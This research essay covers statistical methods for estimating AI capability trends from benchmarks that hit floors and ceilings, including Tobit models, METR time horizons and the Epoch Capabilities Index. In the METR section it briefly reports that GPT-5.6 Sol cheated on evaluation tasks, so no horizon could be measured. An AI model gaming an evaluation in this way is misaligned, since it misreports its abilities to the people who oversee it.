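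The choice therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. A fractional model directly predicts the proportion of a benchmark's tasks that the next model will solve. Estimating how fast capability is growing requires a quantity that can continue past the benchmark's limits. The advice to use least squares doesn't apply in either case, because benchmark scores can rise from 0% to 100% within a few years and a straight line can't follow their average over that range.

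### Noise before and after the limit

Suppose an analyst accepts that capability continues past the ceiling. The choice of model still depends on where the errors enter. Let clip(x) equal x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The Tobit model adds the error before clipping:

y = clip(a + bt + e)

The clipped-linear model, which Ho and colleagues fit by least squares as a variant of their main method, adds it afterwards:

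y = clip(a + bt) + e

A model with a predicted latent value of 1.3 might score 0.97. Tobit treats that score as an exact measurement of latent capability because it lies between the floor and the ceiling, so the error is 0.33. Under the clipped-linear model, the expected score is 1, so the error is 0.03.

This difference is large when the errors' standard deviation s is 0.10, as in the earlier examples. Raising the prediction from 1.0 to 1.3 makes a score of 0.97 about 220 times less likely under Tobit but makes no difference under the clipped-linear model. If the score had been exactly 1, the same change would have doubled its Tobit likelihood. So under Tobit, three wrong answers on a 100-question test are enough to change the result from evidence for a steeper line to strong evidence against it.

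In the worked example, true capability rises by 0.25 per half-year, and the last four of the nine releases are at or above the ceiling. To show the effect on the trend, the table compares the fitted slopes when those four releases score 1.00 and when they all score 0.97.

| Method | Slope if the last four score 1.00 | Slope if the last four score 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.150 | 0.145 |
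| Tobit with the ceiling at 1.00 | 0.303 | 0.154 |
| Clipped line, error added afterwards | 0.250 | 0.244 |

With scores of 0.97, Tobit is barely better than the ordinary line because it corrects for the two zeros at the start but not for the high scores at the end. The clipped line does well here partly because the example has no errors in latent capability.

Methods from machine learning can have the same weakness. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (Teshima, Xu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that uses patterns across rows and columns to reconstruct tables of numbers whose largest entries have been cut off, such as five-star ratings from users who would have given some items more. In a small demonstration with a limit of 10, it restored hidden values of 15, 12 and 16 as 14.9, 11.9 and 15.9. The method doesn't penalise a prediction above the limit if the recorded entry is exactly at the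 limit. But it applies the ordinary squared error to an entry just below the limit, so it would heavily penalise an estimate of 15 for a recorded 9.7.

Real benchmark scores contain errors that arise both before and after clipping. A developer may release a model that is unusually strong or weak for its date, which is an error in capability and so enters before the score is clipped. Careless slips, crashed runs and marking mistakes enter afterwards because they affect the score itself. A full statistical model would have two error terms, but they are hard to tell apart when each AI model has only one score per benchmark.

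A cruder remedy is to choose a cut-off below the apparent ceiling and treat every score above it as "at least" the cut-off. If the analyst records the four scores of 0.97 as "at least 0.90", the Tobit slope returns to 0.29. This discards any real difference between a score of 0.91 and one of 0.99. It also misclassifies some models close to the cut-off, since a model with an expected score of 0.88 may score 0.91 by luck. But it stops one wrong answer from turning a lower bound into an exact measurement.

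### When the limit is unknown

Guessing often raises a benchmark's real floor above 0%, and faulty questions often lower its real ceiling below 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but their main model ranges from 0% to 100%.

If the analyst sets the Tobit ceiling above the real ceiling, the likelihood treats scores stuck at the real ceiling as exact measurements instead of censored ones. Suppose faulty questions hold the last four of the nine releases at 0.94. The fitted slope is then 0.148 with the Tobit ceiling at 1.00 and 0.295 with it at 0.94.

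A binomial model has the same trouble. If three questions in a set of 100 have wrong answer keys, an excellent model scores 97. That result is about 1,550 times less likely with a true success rate of 99.9% than with one of 97%, so the fit will place the model near 97% and leave no room for improvement. The usual repair is to build both limits into the link function:

expected score = g + (c − g) × G(a + bt)

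Here g is the floor, c is the ceiling and G is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic. Each benchmark needs its own g and c. A four-option test might have g = 0.25 and c = 0.94, while a programming benchmark might have g = 0 and a different c.

Econometricians have studied how to estimate such limits from the data. In 1977 Forrest Nelson examined unobserved thresholds that differ between observations, such as the lowest wage each person would accept. Estimating them requires extra assumptions, for example that some known variable affects the threshold but not the latent quantity. Thomas Zuehlke in 2003 and Carson and Sun in 2007 considered the simpler case of one unknown threshold for all observations. If households spend either nothing or at least some minimum, the smallest positive amount in the data is a good estimate of that minimum. Its error is roughly inversely proportional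 to the number of observations, so it shrinks much faster than the error of an average.

The equivalent for a benchmark would be to take the highest score so far as the ceiling. In the spending data, a zero identifies a household as censored, but nothing marks a benchmark score of 0.94 as held down by faulty questions. Luck also pushes the highest score above the true ceiling. Suppose 20 saturated models would each average 94%, and chance moves each score by about one percentage point. The best of them will score around 96%. An analyst who set the ceiling there would treat that one score as censored and the other 19 as exact measurements.

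A ceiling is also hard to distinguish from a genuine slowdown if only one developer's models have levelled off. The evidence for a ceiling is stronger if several developers' models stop at the same score, especially if they fail the same questions. An audit provides independent evidence, but it can also mislead. Models have already scored above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggested. It makes sense to fit the trend with several plausible ceilings and report how much the slope changes.

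### "At least 16 hours"

Tobin's model fits best when someone publishes a measurement as "at least X". METR has done this with its time horizons. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the AI will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, which is a fractional model, to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is censored only when it is longer than the available tasks can measure.

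Long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and that fitting reasonable alternative curves could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

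METR kept reporting point estimates after they became uncertain, and switched to bounds only later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says not to take the number literally because the suite was nearly saturated. A regression would still treat this point estimate as an exact measurement.

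This changed in May 2026, when METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. The same month, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

A Tobit regression can use this result directly. Horizons grow by multiplication, so we measure errors in doublings and assume a standard deviation of one doubling. Suppose one trend line predicts a horizon of 20 hours for the model and another predicts 40. Entering 16 hours as an exact figure favours the 20-hour line by a factor of 2.3, but entering it as a lower bound favours the 40-hour line, because the probability of a horizon above 16 hours is 91% under that line and 63% under the other.

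Even this case doesn't fit Tobin's model exactly. The confidence interval extends down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon may be below the stated bound, but a Tobit ceiling factor treats the bound as certain. An analyst with METR's task-level successes and failures could avoid this problem by using them to estimate the horizons and their trend together.

Other models have no horizon. Metavert reports that METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on tasks. METR also lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, and says it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. These are missing observations, and a Tobit likelihood has no factor for them.

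The limit has since risen. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week. That is longer than any task in the old suite. A regression that covers both periods should therefore censor each horizon at the limit of the suite used to measure it, and replace an old bound if METR retests the same model on longer tasks.

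Some results have bounds on both sides. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The test suite was close to saturation, so the post gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. For a range from l to u and a prediction m, all on the logarithmic scale, the likelihood factor is the probability that the latent value lies between l and u, which is Φ((u − m)/s) − Φ((l − m)/s).

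The human completion times behind METR's chart also contain censored measurements. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed. Someone who ran out of time after eight hours would have needed more than eight, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect if the correction multiplies early and late horizons by similar amounts.

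## How can many benchmarks be combined into one capability trend?

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Even with a Tobit fit, a single benchmark provides little information about models released before or after that period. Estimating a longer trend requires several benchmarks of different difficulty, and enough models tested on more than one of them to link their scales.

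### How long one benchmark lasts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On Epoch's capability scale, a model needs to gain about 35 points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they would take 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

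The shorter-lived benchmark is better at separating models of similar capability while it lasts. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive over a narrow range. Spreading out their difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

Overlapping benchmarks extend the range without this loss. Suppose scores on an easy and a hard benchmark both follow a logistic curve, with log-odds equal to the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. Model A scores 50% on it, or 0 in log-odds, so A's capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, or 2 in log-odds, so B's capability is 2. B also scores 12% on the hard benchmark, or −2 in log-odds, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so C's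 capability is 4.

C is 4 units above A, although they share no benchmark. This comparison depends entirely on B's scores. If B had scored 8% instead of 12% on the hard benchmark through bad luck, C would have been 4.4 units above A.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole table of scores at once. Their model is

expected score = G(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and G is the logistic curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and a larger α makes the score rise more steeply around that point.

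The equation comes from item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark scores instead, because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight.

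The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. WinoGrande's questions have two options, so guessing scores about 50%, which corresponds to a capability of 0 in the equation. WinoGrande scores therefore can't place any model below 0.

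The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources. Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit has 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two fixed values), or about one for every five scores. It minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

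GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. These estimates don't use release dates, so they don't assume that capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues then fit a line against release date through the models that set a new record when they were released. They find that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a model can set a record because the first step overestimated its capability, which raises the line and may change its slope.

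The trend depends little on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of them, the median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period matters more. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the sparse earlier scores lowers the slope to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, possibly because progress has sped up. When the trend is fitted as a line with one bend, the bend falls in spring 2024, and the slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69. However, in the study's simulations, the same procedure often detected an acceleration where there was none.

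### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a harder benchmark with a gentle slope produces much the same scores as an easier one with a steep slope.

Scores near the floor barely constrain a benchmark's estimated slope and difficulty, as a made-up example shows. Two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.6 score 2% and 4% on a new benchmark. The logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 1.19 and a difficulty of 5.27. If the second model had scored 6%, the slope would be 1.90 and the difficulty 4.05. This change of two percentage points in one score lowers the estimated difficulty by 1.2 units, which is more than two years of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year.

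An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty does little harm while every model scores near zero, because the benchmark then has little effect on the models' estimated capabilities. It could do more harm when the first model scores well, since overestimating the difficulty makes that model look more capable than it is. Refitting the whole table with the new scores corrects much of the error, but it also changes published figures.

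### The S-curve against the clipped line

An appendix to the study replaces the logistic curve with the clipped line:

expected score = clip(α(C − D))

The difficulty D is now the capability above which the score rises from 0, and the score reaches 1 at C = D + 1/α. This is the shape of a two-limit Tobit model before noise is added. Ho and colleagues compare the two fits.

| Measure | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
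|---|---|---|
| R² (higher is better) | 0.8641 | 0.8683 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6490.4 | −6472.1 |
| BIC (lower is better) | −5177.7 | −5159.5 |
| Free parameters | 253 | 253 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the model explains. AIC and BIC combine goodness of fit with a penalty for the number of parameters. Both models have 253 parameters, so the penalties are equal and the gap of 18.2 in each criterion is due only to fit.

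The clipped line has the better R² and mean squared error, while the logistic curve has the better AIC and BIC, probably because the two pairs of measures are based on different predictions. The AIC values imply a mean squared error of about 0.0051, roughly half the figure in the table. So the R² and squared errors appear to come from the study's tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the other nine tenths, while AIC and BIC describe the fit to the scores used to fit each model. The logistic curve's squared error is about 1.4% smaller on the scores used for fitting, and the clipped line's is about 3% smaller on the scores held back.

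An AIC gap of 18 means that the observed scores are about 9,000 times as likely under the logistic curve, assuming independent, normal errors of equal size. That would usually be strong evidence, but some of the study's tests reject normality. Ho and colleagues seem right to conclude only that the two models perform similarly in cross-validation.

A clipped line and a logistic curve are hard to tell apart because they differ mainly near the limits. A clipped line that matches the logistic curve's value and slope at its midpoint reaches 0% and 100% where the curve is at 12% and 88%. The largest gap between them is 12 percentage points, which is close to the typical error of about 10 points on a held-out score.

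The logistic curve and the clipped line fit the scores almost equally well, but they can give different capability estimates. On the scale where the logistic slope is 1, a score of 97% puts a model 3.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty under the logistic curve, but only 1.9 units above the midpoint under the matching clipped line. Scores on harder benchmarks will usually resolve the difference, but the choice of curve could matter a great deal for a model that scores near the top of every benchmark it has taken. The appendix gives no frontier trend for the clipped line, so it doesn't show whether the trend would still be 0.55 units a year with that curve.

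### A Tobit model for many benchmarks

A Tobit version of Ho and colleagues' clipped line would add the noise before clipping. For an AI model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

y* = α(C − D) + e

where e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The recorded score is y* clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each pairing of a model with a benchmark then contributes one factor to the likelihood:

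- floor: Φ(−α(C − D)/s)
- interior: (1/s) φ((y − α(C − D))/s)
- ceiling: Φ((α(C − D) − 1)/s)

The likelihood is the product of these factors over all tested pairs. Untested pairs contribute nothing, which is safe only if the decision to test or publish didn't depend on how the model would score.

Limit scores are more informative here than in a regression on one benchmark, because two of them can bound a model's capability from both sides. Suppose a model scores 100% on an easy benchmark, where scores reach 100% at a capability of 1.0, and 0% on a hard one, where scores start to rise above 0% at 1.6. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and s is 0.10. The first score alone would fit any capability well above 1.0. Together, the two scores give a likelihood that stays within 7% of its maximum between 1.15 and 1.45 and falls to about 2% of the maximum at 0.8 and 1.8. This determines the model's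 capability to within a few tenths of a unit, even without an interior score.

An analyst could estimate the capabilities first and fit a trend through them afterwards, as Ho and colleagues do, or build the trend into the model:

C = a + bt + u

Here u is the amount by which a whole AI model stands above or below the trend, with standard deviation w. With one score per model, nobody can separate u from e. With several, they leave different traces, since u shifts all of a model's scores together and e shifts only one. The contribution of one AI model to the likelihood becomes

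∫ (product of its factors at capability C) × (1/w) φ((C − a − bt)/w) dC

which averages over every capability the model might have, giving more weight to those near the trend. A model with only limit scores then enters as a range of possible capabilities instead of a falsely exact point, and that uncertainty carries through to b. The cost is that a straight trend is now an assumption that affects the capability estimates themselves.

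This model is closely related to Tobit factor analysis. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved factors, and the psychometrician Bengt Muthén extended it to censored variables in 1989. Here, capability is the factor and each benchmark's slope is its loading. The usual version treats test-takers as draws from a single normal population. AI models released over several years aren't such a population, but letting average capability rise with t accounts for the most obvious difference.

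### What the analyst must fix

The Tobit version has the same two redundancies as the logistic one, so the analyst must fix the scale's zero and unit by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. As with a single benchmark, they must also set each floor and ceiling.

These choices fix only one scale, so the data must connect every model and benchmark to it. If one group of models were tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, each group would have its own zero and unit, and the two could not be compared. The problem is nearly as bad if every model tested on both an old and a new benchmark scored 100% on the old one, because the data would show that these models are above the old benchmark's range but not how far above. Connecting the two benchmarks therefore requires running the new one on models that still get different scores on the old one.

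The noise needs a restriction too. Suppose each benchmark has its own s and every capability is a free parameter. Some set of capabilities then reproduces the interior scores on one benchmark exactly. As that benchmark's s shrinks towards zero, the likelihood grows without bound, just as it did for the noise-free releases fitted by a single line. Adding more models doesn't prevent this, because each one adds another free capability.

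This happened with real scores when Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale for 782 models to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. When each benchmark had its own error variance, the variances of benchmarks with few scores collapsed towards zero and the likelihood had no maximum, so Zhu used one variance for all 64 benchmarks. A Tobit version could do the same, or use a prior that keeps every s away from zero. A shared s is a strong assumption when one benchmark has a few dozen questions and another has thousands.

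The fitting algorithm may also stop at a peak of the likelihood that isn't the highest. Olsen's proof that the Tobit likelihood has only one peak doesn't cover this case, because each slope multiplies an unknown capability. With a shared s, estimating the benchmarks' parameters while holding the capabilities constant is an ordinary Tobit problem with a single peak, and so is estimating the capabilities while holding the benchmarks' parameters constant. Alternating between these two steps never lowers the likelihood, but it can end on a lower peak, so it is sensible to try several starting points.

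### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Epoch AI turned Ho and colleagues' method into a running index, which now covers 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. A line rising 14 points a year from that score would have reached only about 167 by November 2026.

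Until recently, the index used penalised least squares. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes this method, which is still used in separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian fit starts with a broad distribution of plausible values for each quantity and uses the data to narrow it. The published index is the mean of the narrowed distribution, with a 90% interval.

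The logistic curve for the expected score hasn't changed. What is new is the noise around it. Scores now follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and their standard deviation at an expected score p is

2v√(p(1 − p))

where v is a noise level that differs between benchmarks. If v is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. During the fit, the difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, which settles the zero and the unit. Priors on the noise levels keep them from collapsing. That protection matters, because Zhu found that a beta likelihood without priors also has no maximum on such data.

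Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including any of exactly 0 or 1. A beta distribution can't produce those two values, so Epoch AI first changes them to 0.001 and 0.999.

This differs from censoring. When v is 0.10, the centre of its prior, and a perfect score is entered as 0.999, the beta likelihood is highest at an expected score of about 99%. It is 4.8 times lower at 99.9% and another 9.3 times lower at 99.99%. On ARC-AGI, these expected scores correspond to index values of about 167, 178 and 189. A perfect ARC-AGI score would therefore be mild evidence against a model being at 178, whereas a Tobit ceiling factor would be almost the same at 167 and 178.

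The older least-squares method was closer to censoring in this respect. Its squared error for a perfect score is 0.0001 when the expected score is 99%, and smaller when the expected score is higher, so it never lowered a capability estimate for being too high. The reversed effect is unlikely to matter much for a model with many interior scores on hard benchmarks, because those scores outweigh it. It would matter more for models that score near the top of nearly every benchmark they were tested on, but the rule requiring four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 excludes the most extreme of these models.

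### Precision at the frontier

Zhu found that capability estimates were more precise for stronger models, despite expecting saturation to make the strongest models the hardest to measure. The median standard error of estimated capability falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth. The main reason is that developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks and leave older or smaller ones with few scores. Adding the number of scores per model to the analysis raised the share of variation in the standard errors that it explained from 13% to 69%.

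The finding is good news for trend estimates, which depend on frontier models, but it relies on a statistical model in which saturation can do little harm. Zhu converts each score to log-odds and assumes normal errors with the same standard deviation, 0.449, across that scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% is as informative as a rise from 50% to 67%. As Zhu acknowledges, a score then carries the same amount of information at every level of capability, so the statistical model can't detect a loss of precision near the ceiling. The standard errors reflect where tests are plentiful and probably understate the uncertainty for AI models whose scores are mostly above 95%.

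The extreme case is a perfect score, which three reasonable-looking likelihoods treat very differently. Zhu also moves perfect scores to 0.999, which is 6.9 in log-odds. An expected score of 99% is 4.6, more than five standard deviations lower, so under Zhu's likelihood a perfect score favours 99.9% over 99% by a factor of more than half a million. Epoch's beta likelihood slightly favours 99%, and a Tobit model would barely distinguish between the two.

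Only 89 of Zhu's 4,605 scores, about 2%, were exactly 0 or 1. Halving the boundary adjustment changed the main estimate of price decline only from 0.50 to 0.49 log units a year. The small number of these scores also limits what a Tobit model could add if it censored only at exactly 0 and 1.

Zhu's scale also depends on which benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten that do this, called anchors, behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) or the average gain in capability, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But with each capability treated as exact, the estimated price decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38 a year, because the distances between models had changed. Two indices can therefore rank models almost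 identically and still give different estimates of rates.

### One capability or several

All these methods give each AI model a single number, except Tobit factor analysis, which allows for several factors. Ho and colleagues note that Claude models score higher than predicted from that number on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to score higher than predicted on GeoBench.

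Zhu (2026) tested the assumption in two ways in *One Capability or Many?*, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. In the first test, only one factor stood out from what random data would produce. In a three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

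The second test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the economic benchmarks, three factors explained 80.8% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77.1% for a simple average. The advantage was small but statistically clear, and it extended to most of the other benchmarks. It held only for linear prediction methods. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. A single number captures most of the differences between these models, and the rest seems to be real structure as well as noise.

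A dominant factor is weaker evidence for a single trend than it looks, because two unrelated skills would still be correlated across models if both improved every year. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variance in the main factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no fall. Correlated skills can also improve at different speeds. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether they do, because the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

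The mix of skills being measured also changes along the trend, because older benchmarks mostly consist of short-answer questions, while many newer ones require long programming or office tasks. Scores from models tested on both kinds link them on a single scale. A steady slope on that scale could hide faster growth in one skill and slower growth in the other.

A four-skill Bayesian extension of the index, from late summer 2026, is designed to separate abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering. Each benchmark draws on these skills in its own proportions. The extension also sets a guessing floor for each benchmark, but no matching ceiling for faulty questions. It predicts left-out scores considerably better than a single-skill version.

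Only about 6% of the table is filled, which is too little to determine the extra skills from the scores alone. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The fit became stable only with two added assumptions: that groups of human test-takers follow an order, such as experts doing at least as well as average people, and that each release in a model family is expected to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on practical tasks.

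Nobody had tested models released after mid-2024 on the benchmarks that most clearly define the older question-answering skill, and most scores were already around 90% by then. Estimates of that skill in today's frontier models therefore depend on the assumption that new releases improve on old ones, and the designers left the skill out of their forecasts.

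## How well does the method recover a trend that is already known?

Nobody can observe latent capability, so real benchmark scores can't show whether a Tobit estimate of the latent trend is right. Researchers in other fields have tested the method on data where they knew the answer, either by simulating the data or by imposing a ceiling on complete scores.

### A false slowdown in simulated memory tests

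In *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (2008), Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 people who each took the same test five times. Average ability rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5 points. People differed in their starting level and rate of improvement, and each score had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Wang and colleagues capped the scores at 15, 14 or 13 points and repeated the simulation 500 times. They compared an ordinary growth model, which estimates the average trend and each person's departure from it, with a Tobit version.

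| Ceiling | Share of all scores at the ceiling | Share at the ceiling on the last test | Gain, ordinary model | Gain, Tobit | How often a test on the ordinary model correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.01 | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 5% | 18% | 4.75 | 5.00 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 10% | 29% | 4.52 | 5.00 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 16% | 43% | 4.16 | 5.00 | 0% |

With the lowest ceiling, the ordinary model underestimated the gain by 17% on average. Its estimates also looked more reliable than they were, because their standard deviation across the simulated data sets was only 0.12. The true gain was seven standard deviations above their mean. The Tobit estimates varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but they centred on the true gain.

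The last column, which matters most for anyone who studies the pace of AI progress, gives the results of a standard statistical test that chooses between a straight line and a curve. The test chose the curve in about two-thirds of the data sets even when only 5% of all scores were at the ceiling. The true gain from one round of testing to the next was always 1.25 points, but with the lowest ceiling the average gain seemed to shrink from 1.21 points to 0.75, which would look like slowing progress on a benchmark.

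Two simpler remedies failed. Deleting everyone who had reached the ceiling removed mainly the strongest performers, which made the estimated starting level too low. Treating the ceiling scores as missing was almost as bad as ignoring the ceiling, because the usual methods for missing data assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

A larger sample doesn't help the ordinary method either. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people tested before and after an event, with up to 30% of the first scores at the ceiling. They simulated each of 128 combinations of conditions 1,000 times. In some combinations, average ability stayed the same but individual abilities became 1.5 times as spread out. More people then passed the ceiling on the second test, so the recorded average fell.

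With 30% of first scores at the ceiling, an ordinary t-test wrongly detected a change in 46% of data sets of 100 people and 99% of data sets of 500. The Tobit versions did so in 5% to 6% of data sets, close to the intended 5%. When ability did improve, the ordinary method underestimated the gain by up to 73%, while the Tobit versions' bias stayed below 10% in every condition. However, these Tobit versions estimated a separate spread for each test, which a standard Tobit regression doesn't do.

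### Rankings can survive a ceiling that distorts growth

Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, found a more reassuring result for teachers' value added, an estimate of how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress, based on test scores. They imposed artificial ceilings on pupils' scores and re-estimated value added. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of ceilings. They changed substantially only when the ceilings became nearly as severe as those of minimum-competency tests, which most pupils are expected to pass.

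Value-added estimates compare teachers with one another, so a ceiling that lowers the measured progress of most classes by similar amounts has little effect on the comparison. A benchmark trend compares earlier models with later ones, which reach the ceiling far more often. The finding therefore gives some reason to trust rankings of models released at about the same time, but little reason to trust estimates of growth.

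The ordinary model can even put groups' growth in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues also analysed real data from 608 adults who tried to recall the same 12 words four times. By the fourth attempt, 44% of those under 40 recalled all 12, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. The ordinary model estimated a larger gain for the older group (3.81 words, compared with 3.57 for the younger group). The Tobit model estimated a larger gain for the younger group (4.30 words, compared with 3.96 for the older group).

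Nobody knows the true gains in this case, and it isn't obvious what recalling more than 12 words from a 12-word list would mean. But the ordinary model made the same kind of error in the simulations. With the lowest ceiling, it found a correlation of −0.60 between people's starting level and their improvement, when the true correlation was zero. An analyst who ignored a benchmark's ceiling could likewise wrongly conclude that the leading developer was improving more slowly than its rivals.

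### Why the scores should go in, not the gains

Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, found that some Tobit regressions fail under certain conditions. They simulated the scores of 10,000 patients before and after a hip replacement, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 48, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Their settings imply that, among patients of average body mass index, about 17% of scores were at the floor before surgery and about 54% were at the ceiling afterwards.

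The aim was to estimate how body mass index affects improvement. In one scenario, each step up in weight category lowered both the starting score and the improvement by 3 points, so the correct estimate of the effect on improvement was −3 points per category.

| Method | Estimated effect on improvement (true value −3) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model of all scores | −0.26 |
| Tobit model of all scores | −3.04 |
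| Tobit regression on each patient's gain | −3.78 |
| The same, adjusted for the starting score | −3.61 |
| Tobit regression on final scores alone | −6.13 |

The multilevel Tobit in the second row analyses each patient's three scores together and allows for differences between patients. The regression on final scores gave about −6 because it added the 3-point difference in starting scores to the 3-point difference in improvement. The regressions on gains probably failed because of the floor. A patient whose latent starting score was below zero was recorded at zero, which made the gain look too small, and this happened more often to heavier patients. When starting scores didn't depend on weight, as in a randomised trial, all three simpler Tobit regressions came within 0.1 of the true value.

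A benchmark analyst would risk the same error by running a Tobit regression on each new model's gain over its predecessor. The likelihood should instead use the recorded scores, with those at the floor or ceiling marked as such.

### How much of the benefit is due to Tobit itself

Jacobson and Zou (2023), in *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood*, compared Tobit with another method that allows for censoring. They considered problems with many possible explanatory variables, such as finding which HIV mutations affect the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which tests can't detect at low concentrations. Their methods penalize large coefficients so that most irrelevant variables drop out.

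The simulation covered 30 settings with 100 data sets each. Each data set had 50 or 500 candidate variables, only five of which affected the outcome, and a floor that censored an eighth, a quarter or half of the outcomes. Each method learned from 100 observations and predicted 5,000 new ones. The table gives the mean squared prediction error in the settings with 50 unrelated variables.

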